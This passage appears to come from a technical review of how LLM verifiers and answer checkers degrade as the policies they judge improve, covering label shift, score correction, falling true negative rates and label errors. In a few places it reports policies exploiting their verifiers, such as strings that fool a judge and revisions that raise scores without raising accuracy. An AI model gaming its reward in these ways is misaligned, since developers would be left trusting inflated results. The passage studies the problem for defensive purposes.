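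Here λ is the fraction of correct–wrong pairs in which both solutions answer the same problem. A verifier that guesses a(x) for every solution to problem x has an area of exactly 0.5 on these pairs, but they barely affect its pooled area because λ is usually tiny. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) scores solutions by how certain the model was of each token, and λ averaged about 1% in its data. One of these scores had a pooled area of 0.799, but only 0.583 on pairs from the same problem.

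Bulut also measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct. He scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions by the success rate of the model's other solutions to the same problem, which for 92% of the problems meant a single other solution. This score had an area under the ROC curve of 0.873. He also tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on a separate collection of 128 competition problems, each with 256 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. When the probe read only the first four tokens of a solution, its pooled area was 0.849, but within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions to compare, it was 0.496, no better than chance.

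A verifier may score well without judging individual problems. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.806 for a predictor that gave every task the average difficulty of its benchmark.

Most of these results concern predictors given only part of an attempt, or none of it. They show that a predictor can get a high pooled score without checking the solution, but they don't show that trained verifiers do this. A developer could test a verifier for this by collecting several solutions to each problem and measuring the area under the ROC curve within problems.

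### Heimdall

Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, tried to stop a verifier from learning this shortcut. They built its training data from competition mathematics problems.

1. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. Shi and Jin kept the final write-up of each and removed the reasoning before it.
2. An answer checker labelled the solutions.
3. They dropped every problem whose 16 solutions were all right or all wrong.
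4. They trained a reasoning model on the rest with PPO. It wrote out its checking and earned +1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for one that did not.

The stated reason for the third step was that such problems teach the verifier to be optimistic about easy problems and pessimistic about hard ones. If all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, the verifier earns the full reward by answering "wrong", whatever the solution contains.

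Verification accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training. Shi and Jin used that contest to choose the final checkpoint, so the 2025 AIME is the fairer test. With a majority vote over many verdicts on each solution, accuracy levelled off at about 97.5% on the 2024 contest and 96.0% on the 2025 one.

A run without the third step, the filter, was less accurate, and the gap widened as training went on. Shi and Jin show this only as a curve. They do not report whether the unfiltered verifier was harsher on hard problems, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the filter helps than for their explanation of why it helps.

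Heimdall was also about 90% accurate on solutions by two other policies, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A verifier that had memorized which problems its training policy found hard should do badly on a policy that can solve them. The 90% result is only weak evidence that Heimdall checks solutions, because a verifier can miss many of a strong policy's errors and still have high accuracy.

The filter reduces the incentive to guess but does not remove it. A problem with 15 correct solutions out of 16 stays in the data, and always answering "correct" on it is right 94% of the time. Balancing the two classes over the whole training set does not remove the incentive either, since most of the correct solutions could come from easy problems and most of the wrong ones from hard problems. Drawing equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions for each problem would remove it.

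The filter also requires more solutions per problem as the policy improves. By the formula for GRPO groups with identical rewards, 16 independent solutions include both a right and a wrong one 97% of the time when a(x) is 0.80, 56% at 0.95 and 15% at 0.99. At 0.99, the developer would need about 230 solutions to have a 90% chance of finding a wrong one. The problems that pass the filter are therefore increasingly those that are still hard for the policy.

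Removing all information about difficulty also has a drawback if the verifier will filter solutions to many different problems. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models, which score the quality of responses, to keep the top-scoring 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it lowered the human ratings of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. These ratings measured helpfulness, but the same reasoning applies to correctness, because a filter should prefer solutions to problems that the policy usually gets right.

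### One correction for two groups of problems

Prior correction with a single factor fails when the correct share a(x) changes by different amounts on different problems. Suppose that during training a(x) rises from 0.80 to 0.99 on the easy half of the problems and from 0.10 to 0.30 on the hard half.

| | Share before | Share after | Odds before | Odds after | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
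| Easy problems | 0.80 | 0.99 | 4 | 99 | 25 times |
| Hard problems | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 3.9 times |
| All problems | 0.45 | 0.645 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.2 times |

The overall odds, which are the total number of correct solutions divided by the total number of wrong ones, rose by less than the odds in either group. Easy problems supplied most of the correct solutions, and hard problems supplied most of the wrong ones. Errors on easy problems fell by a factor of 20, but they were less than a fifth of all errors to begin with. Errors on hard problems fell by only 22%.

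Suppose the example verifier, which has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80 in both groups, can also tell easy problems from hard ones, and suppose its scores were calibrated on the old policy.

| Problem | Verdict | Old score | After the global correction | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Accepted | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Easy | Rejected | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Hard | Accepted | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
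| Hard | Rejected | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Every corrected score is too low. The two middle rows had the same score under the old policy, since a bad-looking solution to an easy problem was as likely to be right as a good-looking solution to a hard one. Under the new policy they differ widely, and no single correction factor can separate them. A uniform shift preserves the ranking of all solutions, but a shift that varies by problem preserves it only within each problem.

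A developer who has to estimate the overall share does worse. A verifier that accepts solutions with an old score above 0.5 accepts only those in the first row. On the old data that rule has a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.96, and it accepts 45% of the new solutions. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives a share of 0.54 instead of 0.645, so the correction multiplies the odds by 1.4 instead of 2.2. The formula fails because the mix of easy and hard problems within each class has changed, which changes the rule's TPR and TNR.

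### Estimating the share for each problem

For problems with an answer key, a developer can sample several solutions and count the correct ones. Without a key, the verifier's acceptance rate on a single problem is too noisy to use. With 16 solutions and a(x) = 0.80, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the correct share has a standard error of 15 percentage points.

Grouping similar problems reduces the noise. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the same situation for groups of people, as when a disease becomes more common in one population than in another. They assume that label shift holds within each group, estimate each group's new share from unlabelled data by EM or Black Box Shift Estimation, and correct the scores group by group. In the example above, the verifier accepts 89.3% of solutions to easy problems and 41% of solutions to hard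 ones, and the Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the correct shares of 0.99 and 0.30 from these rates. The developer has to measure TPR and TNR separately for each group, because Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier's TPR depends on how hard the problem is.

Another approach is to predict a(x) from the policy's internal state. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations a model has after reading a question and before writing anything. Probes trained on trivia questions predicted whether the model would answer correctly, both on trivia and on other sets of knowledge questions. Each probe is fitted to one policy, so the developer would have to refit it as the policy changes, which again takes labelled answers.

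The simplest estimate of a(x) that needs no labels is agreement. If 12 of 16 solutions reach the same answer, the estimate is 0.75. This works when correct solutions agree and wrong ones scatter, but it fails when the policy repeats the same mistake. Suppose 14 of 16 solutions give the same wrong answer. The estimate is then 0.875, or odds of 7, but at most 2 of the 16 can be correct, which is odds of at most 1/7. If the example verifier accepts one of the 14 wrong solutions, the corrected score is 0.97.

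Training can make agreement less reliable. Pan and colleagues studied an earlier method that rewards a policy for matching the majority answer among its own solutions. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the solutions grew more alike during training, but the majority answer stayed right on only about 70% of problems. The fraction of solutions that got the right reward fell from about 95% to 80%. When the majority answer was wrong, many early solutions gave a different wrong answer and correctly earned no reward. Later, more solutions gave the majority answer and were wrongly rewarded. An estimate of a(x) from agreement would have risen throughout because the solutions were becoming more uniform, not more accurate.

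A verifier that checks solutions can catch some of these cases. When Pan and colleagues used a verifier to discard problems with a doubtful majority answer, the majority answer was correct on 75% of the remaining problems early in training and 88% at the end.

### Sparse joint shift

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) gives a general theory for a correct share that depends on some of the inputs. Let d be a small set of features of the problem, such as its topic or difficulty level. Under sparse joint shift, the joint distribution of d and correctness c can change in any way, but the distribution of the other features z given both, p(z | d, c), stays the same. The shift is called sparse because d contains only a few of the features. Label shift is the special case in which d is empty.

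One experiment used COVID-19 test results. In the source data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the target data, this was raised to 50% for younger people and 80% for older people. The classifier's accuracy changed by 15.5 points. Black Box Shift Estimation, which assumes a single change for everyone, predicted 26.3 points, and the proposed method predicted 16.7. Under pure label shift, the proposed method did slightly worse than Black Box Shift Estimation because it has more to estimate.

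Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, proved that prior correction carries over, with a separate factor for each value of d:

r′ / (1 − r′) = r / (1 − r) × [a<sub>T</sub>(d) / (1 − a<sub>T</sub>(d))] / [a<sub>S</sub>(d) / (1 − a<sub>S</sub>(d))]

The formula depends on the share correct at each value of d, not on how common each value is. If the same policy is applied to harder problems, a(d) does not change, so the scores need no correction as long as the verifier already takes d into account. For the finished Qwen3-4B-Base policy, a global correction from MATH-500 (84.4% correct) to the AIME (19.3%) would divide the odds by 23, even though a verifier that accounted for difficulty would already have lowered its scores.

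Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, use a version of EM to estimate the new shares without new labels. Ordinary EM averages the corrected scores to get one new share, while their version fits a logistic regression that predicts correctness from d. A developer would first fit the regression to the old, labelled solutions to get a<sub>S</sub>(d) and the first guess for a<sub>T</sub>(d), and then refit it to the corrected scores in each round.

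The regression has only a few parameters, so fitting it takes far less data than estimating a separate share for each problem. It can also detect shifts that a single share misses. In the paper's example, a disease becomes more common among people over 40 (from 40% to 50%) and less common among younger people (from 20% to 10%). With equal numbers in each group, the overall rate stays at 30%, so a global correction would change nothing. A policy that gets better at algebra and worse at geometry could produce the same pattern.

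To use this theory, a developer needs a d that is available without an answer key and means the same thing for the old and new policies. A contest's difficulty level qualifies, but the old policy's success rate doesn't, because it does not exist for new problems. The verifier's scores must also be calibrated at each value of d.

To recover the new shares, Tasche also requires the scores to contain information about correctness beyond what d gives. A verifier that only judges difficulty doesn't meet this condition. Its J is zero among problems of equal difficulty, so its acceptance rate there is the same whatever the policy's correct share. The shortcut that Shi and Jin tried to prevent would therefore also make the per-group correction impossible.

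The remaining assumption, that p(z | d, c) is stable, is weaker than label shift because it allows the mix of easy and hard problems among the wrong solutions to change. It still requires the policy's mistakes at a given difficulty to look the same before and after training.

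## How the remaining errors differ in kind

A strong model's wrong solutions are harder to catch than a weak model's, even when both models worked on the same problems. Zhou and colleagues give the most detailed evidence. They had GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters each solve problems and judge solutions from all 15 models. The problems came from mathematics (2,347), general knowledge (1,196) and verbal reasoning (901).

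### One verifier, fifteen policies

The comparison holds both the share of correct solutions and the choice of problems fixed. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem, and the team kept eight of them, four correct and four wrong where possible. To compare TNRs, they used only problems that all 15 models had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong solution per problem at random from each model. They repeated this sampling eight times and averaged the results.

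In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. TPR changed much less, staying above 0.7 for most pairs of models and rising slightly as the policy got stronger. Part of the drop in TNR could come from a Qwen verifier accepting more wrong solutions when the policy is also a Qwen model, but TNR fell as the policy got stronger for nearly every verifier and in all three subjects. The pattern also held for two verifiers that reason at length, for a 235-billion-parameter verifier and for two other prompts.

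One of their examples suggests why. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the probability that the sum is even is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added the probability of an odd sum to the total and concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o's only mistake was to overlook the case in which both people pick 2, which gave it 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that solution, even though it had found the right answer when judging Llama-3.1-8B's.

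Zhou and colleagues then looked for such surface errors on a larger scale, using GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong solutions for self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. The stronger the policy, the less often its wrong solutions contained any of these. This fits their explanation that strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, though GPT-4.1-mini may have missed subtler contradictions.

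A change in the mix of errors can lower a verifier's TNR even if the verifier judges each kind of error as well as before. Suppose a verifier rejects every wrong solution that has no valid final answer and 60% of other wrong solutions. In the Qwen3-4B-Base run, solutions with no valid final answer fell from about 44% to 5% of the errors, so this verifier's TNR would have dropped from 0.78 to 0.62.

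### Correct solutions to hard problems

The correct class can change too, because TPR depends on difficulty. Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models and divided the problems into four equal groups. TPR rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, while TNR showed no consistent trend, though it also rose for the two verifiers that reason at length. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study's verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest.

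Verifiers seem to wrongly reject solutions because they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one case, a small model correctly gave a probability as 1/3, and GPT-4o rejected the solution because it had calculated 1/5. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind.

As a policy improves, it solves harder problems, so more of its correct solutions belong to the group that verifiers judge badly. Suppose the hardest group of problems accounts for 10% of the old policy's correct solutions and 30% of the new policy's, and the easiest group accounts for the rest. With the rejection rates above, TPR falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The comparison between policies didn't show this effect because it used the same problems for every policy.

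### Does this happen to one policy in training?

This evidence has two limitations. It comes from different models rather than successive checkpoints of one policy, and the verifiers were not trained on the policies they judged. Liang and colleagues addressed the second limitation by building their activation-based verifier, CLUE, separately for each policy from 10,000 of its own correct solutions and 10,000 of its wrong ones. They compared CLUE with GPT-4o on a weaker policy of 1.5 billion parameters and a stronger one of 4 billion.

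| Verifier | AIME | TPR, weaker policy | TPR, stronger policy | TNR, weaker policy | TNR, stronger policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 2024 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| CLUE | 2025 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, final write-up | 2024 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, final write-up | 2025 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o, full reasoning | 2024 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
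| GPT-4o, full reasoning | 2025 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

TNR was 16 to 36 points lower for the stronger policy in four of the six comparisons and 2 to 3 points higher in the other two. GPT-4o's TPR rose by more than 20 points every time, a much larger change than in the 15-model study. Each year's contest has only 30 problems, and the stronger policy failed four of the 2024 problems in all 64 attempts. Those four supplied 256 of its roughly 400 wrong solutions, so a verifier's TNR for 2024 depends mostly on how it judged solutions to them.

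A test on code found no decline in accuracy. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained verifiers to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five, all written by the same weak model, and then tested them on lists written by larger models from the same families. One of these verifiers, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, scored 38.8% on new lists by weak models and 40.5% on lists by strong ones, against 32.1% for guessing. In both cases the wrong programs had failed at least half of their tests, so the errors came from stronger models but were not made subtler. This suggests that accuracy depends on how subtle the errors are rather than on which model made them. But this verifier was so close to guessing that it had little accuracy to lose.

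Evidence from actual training is thinner:

- PRIME, a method that trains a policy and a step verifier together, updates the verifier in every round on the policy's new solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that a step verifier left fixed loses accuracy as training proceeds. Accuracy also depends on the correct share, and a policy can learn to exploit a verifier that rewards it, so this finding alone doesn't show that TNR fell because the errors became subtler.
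- They also describe a policy that trained on rewards from a weak medical judge, which credited each answer for meeting a list of criteria. Among the newly credited criteria, the fraction credited by mistake grew from 39% to 65%. Under a strong judge there was no such trend.
- In another experiment a policy trained for 800 steps with programming tests that let some wrong programs through. The amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow.

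Gupta and Joshi conclude that learned verifiers lose accuracy as the policy changes. They call this a hypothesis for checkers that compare a solution with a reference answer, because its main support is the study of 15 models, which was done outside training and used verifiers without a reference.

The solutions a policy gives its verifier can also shift without any training. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), Qwen3-8B solved hard mathematics problems, criticized its own solutions and revised them for up to 20 rounds. The verifier's scores rose over the rounds while accuracy stagnated. If the share of correct solutions is constant, the average score can rise only if the scores of correct or incorrect solutions have changed. The policy revised its solutions to satisfy the verifier's criticisms, much as a policy in training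 adapts to its reward.

### What the estimate becomes when TNR has fallen

Suppose a verifier had a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.68 on the old policy, and that its TNR has fallen to 0.17 without the developer noticing. The new policy is right 80% of the time. The verifier accepts 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.83 × 0.20, or 92.6%, of the new solutions. The Rogan–Gladen formula with the old rates then gives

(0.926 + 0.68 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.68 − 1) = 0.96

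The developer concludes that 4% of the solutions are wrong, when 20% are. If TPR has not changed, the size of the mistake follows a simple rule:

estimated wrong share = true wrong share × (J now / J before)

J has dropped from 0.63 to 0.12, and the developer sees 19% of the errors, whatever share of the answers is wrong. A policy that solved no problems would appear to be right 81% of the time. The estimated accuracy also stays between 0 and 1, so it doesn't look suspicious.

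Prior correction then introduces its own error by assuming that a verdict provides as much evidence as before. An acceptance now provides much less. On the old policy, an acceptance multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by 0.95/0.32, or 3.0. Now it multiplies them by 0.95/0.83, or 1.1.

| Rates and share used | Chance that an accepted solution is correct | Chance that a rejected solution is correct |
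|---|---|---|
| Old rates, estimated share (0.96) | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Old rates, true share (0.80) | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| True rates, true share (0.80) | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Knowing the true share removes only part of the error. Of 1,000 new solutions, the verifier accepts 926. The developer expects about 12 of those to be wrong, but 166 are.

The estimate can also be nearly right by accident. If TPR has fallen as well, from 0.95 to 0.85, because the policy now solves harder problems, the verifier accepts 84.6% of the solutions and the estimated share is 0.83, close to the true 0.80. The lower TPR offsets most of the effect of the lower TNR on the estimate. But J is now only 0.02, and 80.4% of the accepted solutions are correct, so filtering achieves almost nothing. A developer who checked the estimate against a small sample and found that they agreed would have no reason to suspect the verifier.

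### How much of the lost filtering gain is due to the share

Zhou and colleagues also used verifiers as filters and found that accuracy rose most for weak to medium policies. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B before filtering and 2.5 points more accurate after GPT-4o had filtered both models' solutions. They attribute the small gain for the strongest policies to a falling true negative rate. Some of the decline would have happened even if that rate had stayed constant, because filtering can add less accuracy as the share of correct solutions approaches 1.

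Changing one at a time can separate the two causes. The table keeps TPR at 0.95 and changes the share from 0.50 to 0.80 and TNR from 0.68 to 0.17.

| | Correct share | TNR | Gain | Cut in the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Only the share changes | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 61% |
| Only TNR changes | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 7% |
| Both change | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 10% |

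The gain falls from 0.25 to 0.02, and how this loss divides between the share and TNR depends on which changes first. If the share changes first, it accounts for about 0.13 and TNR for 0.10. If TNR changes first, it accounts for 0.21 and the share for 0.01. The effects are clearer in the last column, which shows the fraction of errors that the filter removes. A higher share alone would have raised this fraction, but the fall in TNR reduces it to a tenth.

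This calculation also works in reverse, to estimate TNR from a published gain. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% with GPT-4o as a filter. If Qwen3-4B had the same chance of success on every problem and GPT-4o accepted 95% of correct solutions, a TNR of about 0.3 would produce this gain. A TNR of 0.80 would have raised accuracy to 98.6%.

A stronger verifier doesn't necessarily help. For strong policies, filtering with GPT-4o gained little more than filtering with Qwen2.5-7B because both had low true negative rates. Zhou and colleagues also found that verifiers that solved easy problems about equally well differed widely in how well they judged solutions to those problems. Accuracy at solving problems is therefore a poor guide for choosing a verifier for an accurate policy.

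### Measuring the rates again

The direct remedy is to label some of the new policy's solutions and measure TPR and TNR on them. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. TPR is easy to measure on an accurate policy because most of its solutions are correct. Measuring TNR requires wrong solutions, and if 5% of solutions are wrong, the developer has to label about 20 to find one.

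| Purpose | Wrong solutions needed | Labels needed if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a fall in TNR from 0.68 to 0.17 | 10 | 200 |
| Measure TNR to within 10 points | 96 | 1,920 |
| Notice a fall in TNR from 0.68 to 0.58 | 140 | 2,800 |
| Measure TNR to within 5 points | 384 | 7,680 |

To detect the large fall, a developer could raise an alarm if the verifier rejects three or fewer of ten wrong solutions. This rule would catch a drop in TNR to 0.17 in 93% of cases and give a false alarm in 2%. The third row assumes an 80% chance of noticing the fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The margins in the second and fourth rows are 95% intervals for a TNR of 0.5, where the uncertainty is greatest. If only 1% of solutions are wrong, all the label counts are five times as high.

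These numbers hold only if the wrong solutions are independent. If each problem has eight wrong solutions, and the verdicts on the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, then 100 wrong solutions give only about as much information as 22 independent ones. Labeling one solution to each of many problems is therefore better than labeling many solutions to a few.

If the problems have an answer key, labelling the solutions takes almost no work. When 95% of solutions are correct, a training step with 1,024 solutions contains about 51 wrong ones, so two steps provide enough wrong solutions to measure TNR to within 10 points. Without a key, someone has to judge about 2,000 solutions by hand to get the same precision. Labelling only the solutions that the verifier rejected would take less work, but it would miss the wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, which are the ones that lower TNR.

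A random sample of 2,000 labels also gives the share of correct outputs, with a standard error of half a percentage point, so the developer no longer needs the verifier to estimate it. The sample still shows how far to trust the verifier's verdicts. When the share and the TPR are both 0.95, the precision of acceptances is 0.98 if the TNR is 0.68, but only 0.956 if the TNR is 0.17, which is hardly better than the 0.95 from accepting everything.

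### Testing for a change within each class

With labels, the developer can simply run one two-sample test on the verifier's scores for the old and new policies' wrong solutions and another on its scores for their correct solutions. Comparing whole score distributions can also reveal changes that harm calibration but leave TPR and TNR the same.

Without labels, the developer can only check whether the new scores fit some mixture of the old correct and old wrong ones. This check detects some changes. The five-score verifier from the section on prior correction gives a score of 0.5 to 10% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, so under label shift that score has a frequency of 10% whatever the correct share. Suppose the correct share is 0.80 and the new policy's wrong solutions all score 0.5. The frequency of that score is then 28%, which no correct share could produce under label shift.

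But the test cannot detect the change that Zhou and colleagues describe. Suppose a fraction h of the new policy's wrong solutions look to the verifier exactly like correct ones, and the rest look like the old wrong ones. The scores are then a perfect mixture of the two old distributions, and any estimate based on them converges to

estimated share = a + h × (1 − a)

The fall in TNR from 0.68 to 0.17 corresponds to h = 0.81. With a = 0.80, the formula again gives 0.96. The new scores exactly match what label shift predicts at a share of 0.96, so the test passes regardless of how much data the developer has or how many different scores the verifier can give. Expectation–maximization would converge to the same wrong share. Only labels or other evidence from outside this verifier can distinguish a policy with few errors from one with well-hidden errors.

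### Retraining on fresh solutions

A verifier trained on the current policy's solutions at least encounters the errors it has to catch. Wu and Raghunathan gave one copy of the model both the reference solution and the policy's attempt, so that it could find the flaw by comparing them. They then trained another copy to produce the same criticism without the reference, and also rewarded it for correct verdicts. With this verifier, Qwen3-8B solved 27.4% of a set of hard problems after 20 rounds of revision, compared with 20.6% with an untrained verifier. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only a little, which suggests that labels provide little training signal when errors are hard to find.

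After reinforcement learning had improved the policy as far as it would go, they repeated the procedure. Starting from the improved policy, they trained a new verifier on its solutions, which again raised accuracy well above what the policy achieved by checking its own work without such training. They did not report how the old verifier would have done on the improved policy, so the experiment shows that retraining works on a stronger policy, but not how much of the benefit came from fresh solutions.

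Retraining may not restore the old true negative rate. Each version of CLUE used solutions from the policy it judged, but CLUE rejected only 51% of the stronger policy's wrong solutions on the 2024 AIME, compared with 87% of the weaker policy's. Retraining also requires many wrong solutions. If 95% of a policy's solutions are correct, a developer would have to label 200,000 solutions to collect the 10,000 wrong ones that each version of CLUE used.

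A judge may also need repeated retraining. Gupta and Joshi describe developers who fine-tuned a judge on the strings that had fooled it. The average number of false acceptances during training runs against the judge then fell from 655 to 42, but a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judge between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

### Weaker assumptions than label shift

Generalized label shift, defined by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, requires only that the verifier's features keep the same distribution within each class. A developer with labelled solutions from both policies can train the verifier to meet this condition. Without labels on the new solutions, the developer can only reweight the old data to the estimated share of correct solutions and then match the overall feature distributions. If that estimate already counts the well-hidden errors as correct, the training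 would teach the verifier to do the same.

Relaxed label shift allows the distribution within each class to change, but only by a limited amount. The correct share can then be estimated only as a range. Suppose TPR has changed by at most e<sub>1</sub> and TNR by at most e<sub>0</sub> since the developer measured them. By Fiedler's formula for the bias, the estimate is off by at most

[a × e<sub>1</sub> + (1 − a) × e<sub>0</sub>] / J

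where J is the old value. With a J of 0.63, a share of about 0.90 and limits of 2 points for TPR and 20 points for TNR, the estimate could be wrong by up to 6 points in either direction, in addition to the sampling error. That is too wide a range to tell a policy that makes errors 4% of the time from one that makes them 10% of the time.

The limits can't be estimated from unlabelled solutions, so a developer could measure TPR and TNR on labelled solutions at several checkpoints and use the largest change between neighbouring checkpoints as the limit for the next one. For example, if TNR has been falling by 5 points per checkpoint, a limit of 5 points is reasonable one checkpoint after the last measurement, and 20 points after four.

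## Wrong labels when true errors are rare

To measure a verifier's TNR again, or to retrain it, a developer needs solutions that are really wrong. The answer checker picks them out, and it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it rejects a fraction f of correct solutions and accepts a fraction g of wrong ones. The share of its "incorrect" labels that are false is one minus its precision of rejections, or

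a × f / [a × f + (1 − a) × (1 − g)]

With g at zero, the formula gives these shares:

| Correct share | False labels if f = 0.07 | False labels if f = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3% | 6% |
| 0.50 | 7% | 12% |
| 0.80 | 22% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 57% | 73% |
| 0.99 | 87% | 93% |

When 95% of solutions are correct and the checker marks 7% of correct solutions wrong (f = 0.07), a set of 2,000 solutions contains 100 wrong ones, and the checker also labels 133 correct ones wrong. With this checker, a policy that never made a mistake would appear to be right 93% of the time.

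False labels can make a stable verifier seem to be getting worse. If the example verifier's verdicts are unrelated to the checker's mistakes, it rejects 80 of the 100 wrong solutions and 13 of the 133 correct solutions mislabelled as wrong, so its measured TNR is 0.40, although its true TNR is 0.80. At a correct share of 0.50, its measured TNR would be 0.75.

False labels could affect the 15-model comparison by Zhou and colleagues. It used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and a problem with a faulty answer key is likely to meet that condition. But false labels are unlikely to explain the whole fall in TNR from 0.68 to 0.17. For a verifier with a TPR of 0.95, they would do so only if 81% of the strong policy's solutions labelled wrong were correct.

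### How often answer checkers are wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers for mathematics in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. They collected 8,000 solutions by four language models to problems from four training sets. GPT-4o judged whether each solution matched the answer key. Two people also judged 200 of the solutions and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

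More than 99% of the solutions that each of the three checkers accepted from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model were correct. But on average the checkers accepted 86% of the correct solutions, and on one of the harder sets as few as 78%. The problems had short answers, and most of the sets' creators had chosen problems that were easy to check, so f may well be higher elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi cite acceptance rates of 35% to 58% for correct answers to general-science questions.

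f also rises as the policy improves. One checker accepted about 92% of the correct solutions by the two long-reasoning models, and more of those by weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that the stronger models solve complex problems whose answers the rules misjudge. The share of false labels therefore grows faster than the table suggests.

The high precision doesn't prove that g is small. If 95% of solutions are correct, a checker that accepts 86% of the correct ones could also accept 17% of the wrong ones and still have 99% precision.

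A larger audit shows that a moderate f can put many correct solutions in the "incorrect" class. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write four solutions to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 226,000 solutions that had a properly formatted answer. Two language models judged these again, and both found 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. A manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were words in the answer or the key, formatting, and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. If nearly all the solutions outside the 226,000 were correct, the 87,000 are only about 10% of all correct solutions.

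For computer code, the usual labeling mistake is to accept wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected, although only about half of those turned out to be wrong. These mistakes put wrong solutions in the "correct" class. When the policy is accurate, they barely change that class but make the "incorrect" class even smaller.

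### Faults in the answer key

A checker that compares answers perfectly can also give false labels when the answer key is wrong or the question has no single answer. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-examined questions from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models of the time and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model was marked wrong. They corrected faulty keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions.

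In most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from badly written questions or wrong answer keys. Of 300 GSM8K questions, 26 were badly written and one had a wrong key. This proportion of faulty questions was higher than the error rates reported for leading models on GSM8K. These counts are lower bounds, since the method misses a bad question if every model's answer matches the key.

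On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model answered every question correctly, so some of the apparent errors were real model errors. A developer who dismisses the last few percent of errors as noise would discard the examples that a verifier for an accurate policy most needs.

Unlike formatting mistakes, errors in the answer key affect every solution to a problem. If the key is wrong and the policy solves the problem 99% of the time, nearly all its solutions are falsely labeled "incorrect". Heimdall's rule of dropping problems whose solutions all have the same label removes many of these cases, but it tends to keep problems where the checker wrongly rejected individual solutions. With sixteen solutions per problem and a 99% success rate, 73% of problems pass the filter if the checker rejects 7% of correct solutions at random, compared with 15% if it makes no mistakes.

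### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Labels based on the final answer also mark solutions as correct when they reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Such solutions are common, and whether they count as errors depends on what the verifier is for.

In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), graduate students in mathematics annotated solutions that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote for competition problems. On 146 problems with a final answer, 117 answers were right, but the annotators found the reasoning sound in only 58 of those (49.6%). None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. Under the study's strict standard, every step had to follow from the earlier ones, and a guess based on a few examples counted as a flaw.

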